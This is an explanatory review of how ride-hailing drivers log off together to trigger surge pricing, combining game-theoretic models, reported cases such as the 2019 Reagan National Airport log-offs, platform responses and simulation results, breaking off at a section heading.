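# Human sellers, platform pricing algorithms and tacit collusion: theory, experiments and market monitoring

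## How platform prices respond to supply, and what counts as collusion

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft connect passengers with drivers. Drivers supply the car and the labour and decide when to work, but the company's platform pricing algorithm sets the price of each trip. Under surge pricing, the fare rises when requests are high relative to the number of available drivers. Drivers who understand this can raise fares by switching off their apps together, so that the algorithm detects fewer cars, and switching them back on once the price has risen. Journalists have reported drivers doing this at Reagan National Airport outside Washington, and drivers in other cities have discussed it in online forums.

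Part of this looks like an ordinary cartel, in which sellers cut supply to raise prices, except that cartel members normally choose their prices and drivers cannot. Some of the conduct rests on open agreement and some on little more than shared habit, and it is hard to tell which from fare records.

### Who decides what

In *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), a case about whether drivers are workers with a right to the minimum wage, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber dictates what drivers earn for a trip because it calculates the fare and forbids them to charge more. Uber had stressed that drivers work when they want and as much as they want. SCL's summary of the ruling, *Uber's app means drivers are workers, says Supreme Court*, said that drivers have no say in their pay "other than by choosing when and how much to work". Drivers can therefore influence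 their pay only through this choice. In coordinated withdrawal, several sellers use it together, making themselves unavailable at the same time so that the algorithm raises the price.

Drivers have less of this freedom once they log on. The UK Supreme Court described how Uber tracked refusals and cancellations and automatically logged drivers off for ten minutes if they turned down too many trips. A driver who wants a better fare therefore has a reason to switch off the app and wait, since offline drivers receive no requests to refuse.

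A higher fare may not reach the driver. Uber used to keep a fixed share of the fare in the UK, at first 20% and later 25%, so at the later rate a fare that doubled from £10 to £20 also doubled the driver's part, from £7.50 to £15. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain that this changed in London in early 2023, when Uber began to calculate the passenger's price and the driver's fee independently. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers and found that Uber took as much as 50% on some trips and that its median cut was larger in the year after the change. Under such a system, drivers could raise the passenger's fare and receive little of the increase.

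Worker Info Exchange International has filed a claim against Uber in an Amsterdam court for drivers in seven European countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The claimants say that Uber's pay-setting system broke privacy law and pushed earnings down (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*).

### The two parts of a fare

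*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) splits an Uber fare into a base cost and a surge fee. The base cost consists of fixed fees plus a charge per minute and per mile. At the 2019 rates the paper lists for Uber's standard service in Washington, a five-mile trip of 15 minutes had a base cost of $11.71, or $15.71 with the airport pickup fee. The base cost changes slowly over the day, as traffic gets heavier and trips take longer. The surge fee depends on the balance of drivers and requests, and it can jump within minutes.

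Uber does not publish its surge formula, but it says on its surge pricing page that a surge starts when an area has more riders than available drivers, and that the calculation is very local and depends primarily on current driver availability and rider demand. Uber also uses forecasts, and staff sometimes cap the surge, for instance in an emergency. Ride-hailing platforms historically multiplied a driver's normal pay by a factor during a surge. Uber's newer version adds an amount to normal pay instead, and Garg and Nazerzadeh's *Driver Surge Pricing* (2019) sets out the theory behind it.

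For their analysis Schröder and colleagues use a simple stand-in for the hidden formula. When requests outnumber the drivers online,

surge fee = maximum surge × (requests − drivers online) / requests

and otherwise the surge fee is zero. Suppose the base cost is $10 and the maximum surge is $20.

| Situation | Drivers online | Requests | Surge fee | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 10 | 10 | $0 | $10 |
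| Several flights land and requests double | 10 | 20 | $10 | $20 |
| Five drivers go home | 5 | 10 | $10 | $20 |
| Five drivers stay in the car park with their apps off | 5 | 10 | $10 | $20 |

This rule depends only on the ratio of drivers to requests, so halving the drivers has the same effect as doubling the requests. The row for drivers who went home and the row for drivers in the car park contain the same numbers. The car-park row shows an induced shortage, which appears in the platform's data because sellers who are present have made themselves unavailable. Uber's real formula is surely more complicated, but any surge rule needs some measure of available drivers, and the drivers control that measure.

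Unlike drivers who went home, drivers in the car park can return and take the $20 trips. The tactic depends on a delay, because if the software recalculated the instant they came back, it would count ten drivers and ten requests, the fare would drop to $10 and they would gain nothing. Schröder and colleagues assume that returning drivers can accept a passenger before the algorithm reacts. This seems fair, since Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, note that platforms usually limit how fast prices move, partly because riders dislike erratic fares and partly because drivers need time to reach a surge area before the surge ends.

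### Three ideas from game theory

A driver's gain from switching off depends on what the other drivers do. Economists analyse such situations as games and look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players, and a game can have several.

In a simple example, two drivers wait at the same spot, and each can stay online or switch off until the fare rises. If both stay online, each earns 4 for the evening. If both switch off, each earns 10. If only one switches off, the driver who stays online gets the higher fare and most of the passengers and earns 18, while the other earns 2. Each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does (18 rather than 10, or 4 rather than 2), so both stay online and earn 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game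 in which one choice is always better for each player individually, yet both end up worse off than if both had chosen the other way. The driver who earns 18 is free riding, which means gaining from a price rise that others produce by withholding supply, without withholding any oneself.

The game changes if the driver who stays online alone earns 8 instead of 18, perhaps because the fare hardly moves when one car goes offline. A driver who expects the other to switch off should now switch off too, earning 10 rather than 8, and a driver who expects the other to stay online should also stay online. The game therefore has two equilibria, one with both drivers offline and one with both online. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep to their posts, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Neither driver gains by staying online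 if the other switches off, but each has to be sure that the other will.

How easily drivers can coordinate on going offline depends on which of these games they are in. In a stag hunt, a brief message or a known habit may be enough to get everyone to do it. In a prisoner's dilemma, drivers also need a reason not to cheat once the others have gone offline. Schröder and colleagues find that the game changes with demand. When riders do not react to price, their two-driver game is a prisoner's dilemma at low demand and a stag hunt at somewhat higher demand. At still higher demand, each driver does better by going offline whatever the other does.

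### When it pays not to cheat

Drivers who work the same airport meet repeatedly, which can give them a reason to cooperate. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) describe how this works among firms in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. In the simplest version, they retaliate by returning permanently to normal competition. The profit a firm would lose from retaliation must outweigh its short-term gain from undercutting, and retaliating must be in the other firms' own interest.

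The condition can be written down exactly. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller puts on the next period, so that 1 dollar then is worth δ dollars now. A seller who colludes for ever receives the collusive profit in every period, which is worth (collusive profit) / (1 − δ) today. A seller who cheats receives the deviation profit once and the punishment profit from then on, worth (deviation profit) + δ × (punishment profit) / (1 − δ). Comparing the two, colluding pays if

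δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − punishment profit).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, these profits are 18, 10 and 4, so δ must be at least (18 − 10) / (18 − 4) = 8/14, or about 0.57. A driver with a δ of 0.6 values collusion at 25 and cheating at 24, so the driver colludes. At a δ of 0.5, the values are 20 and 22, so the driver cheats.

Collusion is harder to sustain when there are more firms. In the base case of Ivaldi and colleagues, n identical firms share the collusive profit equally, a firm that undercuts takes all of it for one period, and every firm earns nothing during the punishment that follows. Collusion is then sustainable only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. For fifty drivers outside an airport it would be 0.98, but the true threshold should be lower because a driver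 can carry only one party at a time and so cannot take the whole market by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues also point out that collusion is difficult to sustain where newcomers can enter easily, and any driver who drops off a passenger nearby is a newcomer. The next round may be only minutes away, which should put δ close to 1, but a driver who may never meet the same colleagues again has much less to lose by cheating.

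Meeting the condition also means only that collusion could last, not that it will begin. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Explicit and tacit collusion can both produce a supracompetitive price, which is one above the price that independent, competing sellers would reach. In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree to raise prices or cut supply. In tacit collusion, competitors have no agreement but sustain higher prices because each expects the others to respond to its conduct. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that tacit collusion may not be "collusion" in the legal sense, even when the outcome resembles that of an official cartel.

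The inequality for δ is the same in both cases. Awaya and Krishna observe that antitrust law draws a sharp line at communication, while most models of repeated games give no justification for it, because talking does not raise a cartel's profits in those models. In practice, talking does seem to raise profits. Awaya and Krishna quote Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx, two economists who study cartels, as saying that for many firms repeated interaction alone "is not enough in practice". *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets where sellers can raise profits without communicating and of others where they would have to talk. Drivers could plausibly be in either situation.

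The distinction therefore rests on how sellers arrived at their conduct, which a price series does not record. (Courts have their own tests of what counts as an agreement.)

### Four histories behind the same data

If a platform's records for one evening show drivers going offline, the fare rising, and the drivers coming back, there are at least four possible explanations.

A single driver who goes offline may be holding out for a better fare, which is no more collusion than a shopper refusing to buy at today's price. The effect on the fare is also usually small. Under the rule above, if one of ten drivers goes offline when there are ten requests, the fare rises by $2, and if one of a hundred does so when there are a hundred requests, it rises by 20 cents.

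Many drivers may have done the same thing independently. They look at the same map of busy areas, know the same flight times, and may all find $10 too little. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work on drivers who go offline shortly before a large event ends because they expect prices to jump. In their own model, a single driver can also gain by leaving and waiting for a better price when a platform is cutting prices quickly to use up spare drivers. The fare may rise as much as it would under a conspiracy, but if each driver would have switched off regardless of how they expected the others to respond, this is neither tacit nor explicit collusion.

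Drivers may instead have been following a practice they learned from forums. Yu and colleagues quote a driver who wanted someone to hold up a sign at the entrance to Los Angeles airport reading "stay logged off until 2.5x", meaning until fares reached two and a half times their normal level. Newcomers who have read such posts and see colleagues waiting are colluding tacitly if they join in expecting each driver to hold off as long as the others do and to give up if too many cheat. This is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because a forum post is itself communication. General advice read months ago falls far short of an agreement, but if someone asks the drivers at one airport to stay off tonight and they post replies promising to do so, that is explicit coordination.

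Finally, the drivers may have all switched off on a signal, such as a shout or a message to the group. This is explicit coordination, because they have communicated and act together on a shared understanding of what the signal means. It is still explicit even though no one signs anything, no one can enforce it, and the temptation to switch back on early is as strong as before. The simultaneous log-offs reported from Reagan National look much more like explicit coordination than tacit collusion.

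Journalists and researchers often discuss these behaviours together. Yu and colleagues call both the airport log-offs and the forum advice "collective", and they assume that drivers know how many colleagues are waiting offline, reasoning that drivers typically coordinate the behaviour. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, review models of equilibrium log-offs, hidden supply and coordinated log-offs in a single paragraph on strategic drivers. Grouping them is reasonable for someone designing a pricing rule, since the fare responds to all of them in the same way, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone has colluded. A model in which log-offs form a Nash equilibrium does not establish whether real drivers reached that equilibrium by talking.

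### Sellers with pricing software of their own

Much of the writing on algorithms and collusion is about a different arrangement, in which each seller uses its own software to set its price. A shop on an online marketplace may use a program that checks rivals' prices and adjusts the shop's prices many times a day. In a summary of a 2017 discussion, the OECD recorded the worry that such programs let firms detect price cuts and retaliate very fast, and that firms could use them to signal, monitor one another and punish deviations automatically, without needing to talk. Faster retaliation makes collusion easier to sustain because it shortens the period in which a cheating firm can profit.

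A ride-hailing platform's algorithm sets prices for all drivers, so drivers can coordinate only on whether to be online, and a driver cheats by staying online while the others are off. Drivers who log off together exploit a rule that the platform wrote for its own purposes, whereas a marketplace seller uses its own pricing program. Evidence from one setting therefore does not automatically apply to the other. Evidence that two pricing programs learn to keep prices high, for example, is little help in predicting whether fifty drivers can all stay offline.

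The two arrangements may move closer together. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions, including those on pay, but not the formulas. Wang and Fielbaum simulated drivers who give the disclosed rules to a large language model and let it decide whether to accept paid offers to move to another part of the city. They did not test surge log-offs. With 500 simulated drivers in Manhattan, disclosure cut the share of offers declined from about 80% to 25%, so drivers who know a rule may also cooperate with it more. However, these agents did not remember earlier decisions, so they could not have punished a colleague for cheating.

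## What drivers and couriers have been reported to do

Nearly all the direct evidence that drivers log off together to raise fares comes from drivers themselves, in forum posts, interviews with academics and on local television. The best-known accounts are a 2017 study of Uber drivers in London and New York and two 2019 television reports, the first from Reagan National Airport.

### Forum posts and interviews

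Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, studied how drivers cope with algorithmic management, in which software does the work of a supervisor. Using forum posts and interviews with Uber drivers, they found that drivers regain some control by guessing, resisting, switching and gaming the system. In August 2017 the University of Warwick, which named Ola Henfridsson as a third researcher, reported that the team had interviewed drivers in two cities and analysed 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net, an online forum for drivers.

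In the exchange that the press reported, a London driver told the others to stay logged off until surge pricing began. Someone asked why, and IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy* quotes the answer: "Less supply high demand = surge." Another driver warned that Uber would find out. The first driver replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week, and promised a mass switch-off soon.

These posts are good evidence that some drivers understood the pricing rule and publicly tried to recruit others, but weak evidence that many drivers then switched off, since "every week" is one poster's claim and the promised switch-off was still in the future. The university's headline described drivers as "going offline en masse". Zalmanson was more cautious two years later, when he recalled to ABC News "some incidents where drivers attempted to coordinate online" by avoiding certain areas (Youn and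 Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*).

Drivers in the study also went offline for reasons unrelated to surge. Some accepted a first passenger on UberPOOL, Uber's shared-ride service, and then logged off to avoid picking up anyone else. Most also multi-homed, meaning they worked on two or more platforms and switched between them. A driver who disappears from Uber may therefore be carrying a Lyft passenger.

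Uber replied that many of the comments behind the research were "untrue" and that the practice was not widespread. A column called *Your Private Driver* went further, arguing that drivers had long talked about forcing a surge this way but had never acted on it, and that the forum's users were only a small part of the workforce.

For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) collected about 1,350 items from five drivers' forums between December 2014 and September 2015 and interviewed seven drivers in depth. Some drivers reported experimenting with ways to game surge pricing. Rosenblat and Stark caution that people who post on forums may hold stronger opinions than other drivers, or may have gone there because something went wrong. They also quote a 2014 email in which Uber warned a driver about what they call "surge manipulation". A passenger had complained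 that the driver cancelled a trip to wait for a surge, which a driver can do without coordinating with others.

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* has the largest collection of these reports, drawn from about 980,000 UberPeople.net posts from January 2015 to August 2021 and interviews with 18 American drivers. One driver, who drove full-time from 2015 to 2021, said that drivers used to tell each other not to turn on the app until they reached a place, and so "drive up a surge". This worked for short periods, until Uber adjusted the algorithm. The same driver also described going to an area where a surge was about to start and turning on the app when it did. This second tactic takes good timing but no cooperation, and the two tactics are easy to confuse in an interview.

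This driver also said that drivers who had found ways to make money would not explain them on open forums, because they believed the companies had people reading there, and moved to private groups instead. If this was common, it affects how to read all the forum studies, because the open forums would contain plenty of boasting and few of the log-offs that drivers actually organised.

### Reagan National Airport, 2019

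The most detailed account of a coordinated withdrawal was broadcast in May 2019 by WJLA, a Washington television station. *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described a car park outside the airport where 120 to 150 drivers waited, sometimes for hours, for the evening rush. Several times a night, the station said, they all turned off their apps for a minute or two. The travel blog Live and Let's Fly reproduced much of what the drivers told the reporters.

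The drivers knew when flights would land. About five minutes before a landing, people standing at the corners of the car park passed along a call to switch off, and the drivers turned off their apps together. One person kept watching the fare, and when the surge reached about $13, everyone switched back on and took trips at the higher price. One driver mentioned surges of "$10, $12, sometimes $19", and Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* gave a range of $5 to $19. If the $13 was added to the passenger's fare, the five-mile airport trip that cost $15.71 at 2019 base rates would have cost $28.71.

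A car park suits this kind of explicit coordination better than a forum does because everyone can hear the call and see who is there, though they cannot easily see whose app is still on.

Parts of the story seem inconsistent. Drivers who went offline five minutes before a landing and stayed off for only a minute or two would have been back online before anyone left the plane. Perhaps they stayed off longer than the station reported, or were raising the fare for passengers from an earlier flight. One driver also said everyone would get the surge, which cannot have been true in any round with more drivers than passengers.

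Another driver said that "100 percent" of those waiting took part, and the scheme may have needed close to that. Suppose 150 drivers are waiting and 20 passengers request a ride. Under the simple surge rule used by Schröder and colleagues, the fare rises only when fewer than 20 drivers are online, so at least 131 have to switch off. The surge would reach three quarters of its maximum with five drivers still online, and there would be none with 20. Uber's real formula is different, but with so many cars waiting, a small group of drivers probably could not have raised the fare much on their own.

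Drivers from across the country told similar stories in a second WJLA report in June, according to Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* (2019). One, who runs a YouTube channel about driving, said that people had been doing this for a long time and that the first rule was not to talk about "Surge Club" (Mamiit, *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club*). Drivers said the resulting surge was $10 to $20.

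Many outlets reported the story, but most repeated the station's interviews and so added no independent evidence. ABC News, however, asked Drive United, an informal drivers' union, for comment. The group did not deny the practice and said it should surprise no one that drivers were "finding ways to work together within Uber and Lyft's terms".

### What drivers say about their pay

The drivers at Reagan National said they had turned to log-offs because their pay no longer covered their costs, and they accused Uber of taking 35% to 40% of the fare. Many of the drivers who spoke to WJLA for the second report said that they would rather not take part but that three years of pay cuts had forced them to.

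The 35% to 40% is higher than the commission of 20% to 30% that Rosenblat and Stark give for Uber's standard service around 2015, but both figures can be right. The minimum fare in Savannah, Georgia, was $5 at the time. Uber first took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver with $3.20 at most. Uber's share of the passenger's payment was at least 36%, because flat fees take up more of the fare on short trips. More recently, Consumer Reports (2026) estimated that Uber and Lyft keep between 43% and 49.5% of each fare.

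Surge pricing could raise a driver's income substantially. In MPR News' *Uber plans to kill surge pricing* (2016), a driver showed reporters months of pay stubs. He made about $11 an hour when there was little surge and $16 or $17 when there was a lot, and he said he could not afford to drive without it. He was not accused of manipulating surge, but drivers might want to do so for that much extra pay.

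Zalmanson also suggested that drivers who feel isolated and see the software as a black box that works against them sometimes try to game it to regain a sense of control. This is plausible for the forum posters, but the airport drivers had set a target of about $13 a trip, and money seems enough to explain their behavior.

### How Uber and Lyft responded

In 2017 Uber said the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that technical safeguards helped prevent it. In 2019 it said the same about Reagan National in almost the same words. It did not answer Gizmodo's further questions about the airport, but pointed to a 2015 newspaper article about a different trick, in which drivers accept rides and immediately cancel them. After the second WJLA report, Uber said it had taken steps against fraudulent behaviour at airports and was reviewing the allegations, and that drivers who did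 this could lose their accounts.

Lyft told Gizmodo that it took allegations of fraud very seriously, that such conduct broke its community guidelines, and that it was discussing the practice with the airport. It also disputed the complaints about pay, saying that drivers earned more than $20 an hour on average, that hourly earnings had risen 7% in two years, and that more than three quarters of drivers worked less than ten hours a week. But drivers pay for their own fuel and repairs, and Gizmodo cited studies finding that Uber drivers could earn less than the minimum wage after such expenses.

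Uber's denial deserves some weight, because only the company can see every driver's status. Zalmanson himself said that only Uber could detect these patterns with anything close to certainty. But Uber had an obvious reason to reassure passengers, and in these replies it neither published a count of suspected log-offs nor described its safeguards. The practice could also be "not widespread" and still happen every night at one airport.

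### Log-offs among other tactics

Drivers and couriers have found many other ways to influence the software that manages them. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) lists 30 cases of "algorithmic collective action", in which a group uses features of a technology to push back against it. The cases come from forums, Facebook groups, Reddit threads, newspapers and academic papers. It classifies eight as collective information sharing, 21 as collective strategizing, and one, about truck drivers and their electronic logging devices, as both.

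Some information sharing is modest. For example, some Uber drivers tell each other in a group chat whether a surge area on the map really pays, which doesn't reduce the number of cars on the road. Strategizing means agreeing on a joint plan and carrying it out. Entries of this kind include "Uber surge club", Amazon Flex couriers who hung phones in trees to gain an advantage in getting location-based offers, and drivers who worked with restaurants on artificial orders to meet bonus targets.

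Only three of the 30 cases clearly consist of workers withholding labour from a platform to raise pay: the Uber log-offs, a one-day protest in which Postmates couriers accepted only one type of offer, and the #DeclineNow campaign, in which DoorDash couriers turned down low-paying orders. Many of the others have little to do with work, such as fans boosting a song on Spotify. The list shows the range of tactics but not how often people use them, because it counts each tactic once. Its entry for log-offs cites Möhlmann and Zalmanson, so it does not independently confirm their study.

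### Strikes and price floors

Drivers also turn off their apps when they strike. On 8 May 2019, about a week before the Reagan National story spread, Uber and Lyft drivers around the world logged off for part or all of the day to protest against low pay and working conditions. Unlike strikers, who want the company to notice and change its terms, the drivers in the car park wanted the software to react and would have preferred the company not to notice.

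In a later dispute at the same airport, WUSA9 reported that striking drivers demanded higher pay and protection against losing their accounts without justification. They also asked passengers to join them in switching off the Uber and Lyft apps for 24 hours, whereas drivers trying to force a surge would want passengers to keep requesting rides.

Recent reports from India and Latin America mostly describe open protest. In August 2026, some app-based drivers at Mumbai airport stopped accepting bookings, and passengers waited longer. Free Press Journal's *App-Based Cab Drivers Observe Strike At Mumbai CSMIA Airport* (2026) reported that the drivers demanded higher payouts, action against bike taxis and fixed fares, which are close to the opposite of surge pricing. In Brazil, Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2023) reported that protesting drivers set off in a motorcade from Santos Dumont airport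 in Rio de Janeiro and called on the government to guarantee them minimum earnings.

Workers can also agree on a minimum price themselves and refuse offers below it, as the DoorDash couriers did at $7 an order. This is closer to a cartel's price list than a strike is, because the workers name a price. But they stay online and decline offers openly, so the platform can see that they are there.

Detailed accounts of covert log-offs from India, Africa or Latin America are hard to find. This may be because researchers and English-language reporters have looked there less, rather than because drivers there do it less. A strike can also raise fares as a side effect, which gives drivers a reason to free ride by working through it. Sigg and colleagues quote the observation that the only Uber driver on the road "could make a lot more money" than usual.

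### How common, how costly and how many refuse

These sources cannot support an estimate of how often drivers do this. The forum studies looked for tactics and did not sample drivers at random, and the television reports started from places where someone had already noticed the practice. Some evidence also suggests that collective action is unusual. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, set out to explain why gig workers organise so little, and found isolation and resignation. There is also little research on the company side. Dasgupta et al. (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, observe that research on these platforms has relied mainly on workers' experiences and anecdotes. They interviewed 37 platform managers instead, but in food and grocery delivery, where the tactics may differ.

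The effect on fares is just as uncertain. The $5 to $20 figures are drivers' recollections, probably of the nights they remembered best. The drivers timed their log-offs to landings, and airport fares rise without manipulation when several flights land together, so some of a $13 surge might have appeared anyway. Recorded fares from the same airport are better evidence of the effect than drivers' memories.

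We know least about the drivers who refused. The claim that every driver took part came from a participant, who had little reason to mention any defections to a television crew. A driver who left the app on would probably have picked up a passenger and left the car park, so would not have been there to be interviewed.

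## Models of drivers who log off to raise the fare

Researchers can use models to work out when it would pay drivers to log off together, what a driver could gain by refusing, and who would be worse off, but not how often drivers do it. The results vary considerably. In one simulation drivers earn about 20% more by logging off, while in another model they lose most of what they would otherwise have gained from driving.

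### Two drivers

In the simplest model, by Schröder and colleagues, two drivers compete for an average of D passengers, where D is between 1 and 2. Each driver can carry one passenger, and each either stays online or switches off until the fare has risen. Under the surge rule from the car-park example, there are three possible fares:

low fare (both online) = base fare

middle fare (one online) = base fare + maximum surge × (D − 1) / D

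high fare (neither online) = base fare + maximum surge

Drivers keep the whole fare and, as in that example, can return before the algorithm reacts. If both stay online, each has a D/2 chance of a passenger and earns D/2 × the low fare on average. If both switch off, each earns D/2 × the high fare on average. If only one switches off, the driver who stayed online is sure of a passenger and earns the middle fare. The other driver gets the remaining demand and earns (D − 1) × the middle fare on average.

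The table shows average earnings for a base fare of 1 and riders who will pay any price.

| Demand (D) | Maximum surge | Both online | Online alone | Offline alone | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.33 | 0.75 | 2.11 | 1.06 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 3.33 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.13 | 2.38 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

With demand at 1.5, logging off pays a driver more whatever the other driver does (1.06 rather than 0.75, or 3.25 rather than 2.11). It is therefore a dominant strategy, so the drivers don't need to trust each other or even talk.

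When demand falls to 1.1 and the maximum surge stays at 3.33, the game becomes a stag hunt. If the other driver logs off, a driver earns 2.38 by logging off too and 1.30 by staying online. Logging off alone earns almost nothing. Schröder and colleagues treat staying online as the likely outcome here because it is less risky. That prediction seems too cautious for a surge this large, since on these payoffs a driver does better by logging off if there is more than a 28% chance that the other will too.

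With demand at 1.1 and a maximum surge of only 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each driver earns 0.55 instead of 0.83.

Schröder and colleagues use a phase diagram to show which outcomes are equilibria at each level of demand (D) and maximum surge. Two comparisons set its borders. If the other driver is already offline, logging off earns a driver more when D/2 × the high fare exceeds the middle fare. If the other driver stays online, logging off earns more when (D − 1) × the middle fare exceeds D/2 × the low fare. At a maximum surge of 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until demand reaches about 1.58 and a stag hunt until about 1.71, above which logging off is dominant. At a maximum surge of 3.33, there is no prisoner's dilemma, and logging off becomes dominant at a demand of about 1.36.

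### When riders give up

Some riders will take a taxi or a train if the fare rises. Schröder and colleagues assume that each increase equal to the base fare drives away a fixed fraction of the original riders, and they draw the map for fractions of 0, 0.15 and 0.30.

Logging off was dominant when demand was 1.5 and the maximum surge was 3.33. With the same values and a fraction of 0.15, if the other driver stays online, logging off now earns 0.53, because fewer passengers are left over, and staying online earns 0.75. If the other driver logs off, logging off earns about 1.6 and staying online earns 2.11. Staying online earns more in both situations, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. At a fraction of 0.30, the full surge drives away almost all passengers, and two drivers who log off together earn nothing.

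The area of the map where logging off pays therefore shrinks quickly. At 0.30, logging off remains a reliable equilibrium only if demand is at least about as high as the number of drivers and the maximum surge is below roughly 1.5 times the base fare. A large maximum surge helps drivers if riders will pay any price but hurts them otherwise, which complicates the case for surge caps.

This fits the places where reporters have found drivers logging off. Business travellers whose employers pay for the ride care little about the fare, and late at night there may be no train. However, the reports also describe car parks with many more drivers than passengers, and in the model a surplus of drivers makes logging off riskier.

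### From two drivers to 160

Schröder and colleagues use a one-off game with as many requests as drivers to show that cheating becomes more attractive in larger groups. If the base fare is 1, the maximum surge is 3.33 and the fraction of riders lost is 0.15, a driver acting alone gains by logging off only in a group of three or fewer.

A larger group can still gain by acting together. Its total earnings are highest when 85% of the drivers are offline while the fare is set. The fare rises to 3.83, a little over 40% of riders give up, and the drivers average 2.20 each instead of 1. The 15% who stay online earn 3.83 each, while those who log off average 1.92. All the drivers are better off than before, but they would all rather be among those who stay online.

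The same paper then simulates an airport with 160 drivers, using figures loosely based on Reagan National. Two riders a minute check the price. A round trip takes about 30 minutes, the base fare is $16, and a surge can add up to $20. Each rider has a maximum fare between $16 and $54, checks again every two minutes if the price is too high, and leaves after ten minutes. If nobody logs off, about 100 drivers are waiting at any time. The surge begins only when fewer than 60 are waiting online, so at least 40 have to log off before the fare rises.

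Drivers who always stayed online earned an average of $12.07 an hour. The average rose to $13.64 when drivers were willing to stay offline for up to 20 minutes and joined only one surge per trip, and to $14.43 when they were willing to stay offline for as long as the group needed. The 20-minute version produced short, repeated surges like those in the fare data from the same paper.

The averages don't show that cooperating was riskier without the 20-minute limit. With the limit, the lowest-paid driver made $12.98 an hour, more than the average without log-offs. Without it, the lowest-paid driver made $11.23, so at least one driver lost money by cooperating.

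Schröder and colleagues conclude that the incentives in dynamic pricing are enough on their own to cause such shortages. Their simulation does not show this, because its drivers do not respond to their own incentives. They follow a strategy calculated to maximise the group's earnings and cannot deviate from it. The researchers also chose some settings so that surges would appear, although the pattern held when they varied those settings.

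The model also assumes that the fare adjusts instantly, so a driver who comes back online lowers it at once and cannot profit from a surge that he or she helped to cause. This is less favourable to drivers than the two-driver game and probably less favourable than reality. But the model also counts time spent offline towards a driver's place in the queue for passengers. If logging off meant going to the back, the drivers nearest the front would have the most to lose and would probably refuse to do it.

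### Drivers who take turns

*Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (Tripathy, Bai and Heese, 2023) studies a market over a long period instead of a single surge. Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, gives the full derivation. It also reports that researchers at Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, told the team that Didi's drivers log off in a coordinated way. This is second-hand, but it is one of the few accounts from a platform's side.

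In this model riders dislike both high prices and waiting. The number of trips they request per unit of time is

demand = λ̄ × (1 − p − sρ²)

where λ̄ is the number of people considering a trip, p is the price, and s is their sensitivity to waiting. Utilisation, ρ, is demand divided by the number of trips that the drivers online could complete, and its square stands in for waiting time. Prices are on a scale where the keenest rider would pay 1 for a trip with no wait.

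The platform has a base price and a surge price, and it charges the surge price when utilisation would stay above a threshold even after the increase. If it used current utilisation instead, the price could flip back and forth, because a surge could drive away enough riders to bring utilisation below the threshold.

Drivers turn up if they expect to earn at least their personal minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those who turn up can agree that only some of them will appear online at a time. They take turns. After each trip, a driver goes offline and waits for a set number of other trips to finish before returning, so everyone earns the same.

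Suppose 100 people are considering a trip and 100 drivers are registered. Each driver can complete two trips per unit of time, s is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The base price is 0.25, the surge price is 0.5, and drivers receive 75% of either price.

If nobody colludes, the base price applies. About 33 drivers turn up and complete 59 trips, and each earns 0.33. Utilisation is 0.89, above the threshold, but the surge does not start because utilisation would drop to 0.54 at the surge price with everyone online.

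Drivers have to hold utilisation at 0.8 to trigger it. Demand is then 100 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.64) = 37.2 trips. Each online driver completes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 trips, so the group needs 37.2 / 1.6, or about 23 drivers online. The higher pay attracts 37 drivers in total, and the other 14 wait their turn offline. Each driver's earnings rise to 0.37.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the platform always charged 0.5 and nobody logged off. Riders' surplus is the most that riders would have paid, minus the price and the cost of waiting.

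| | Base price, all online | Surge price, drivers collude | Price of 0.5, all online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who turn up | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| Drivers shown online | 33 | 23 | 41 |
| Trips | 59 | 37 | 44 |
| Earnings per driver | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Platform revenue after driver pay | 3.70 | 4.65 | 5.51 |
| Riders' surplus | 17.5 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

### Why waiting matters

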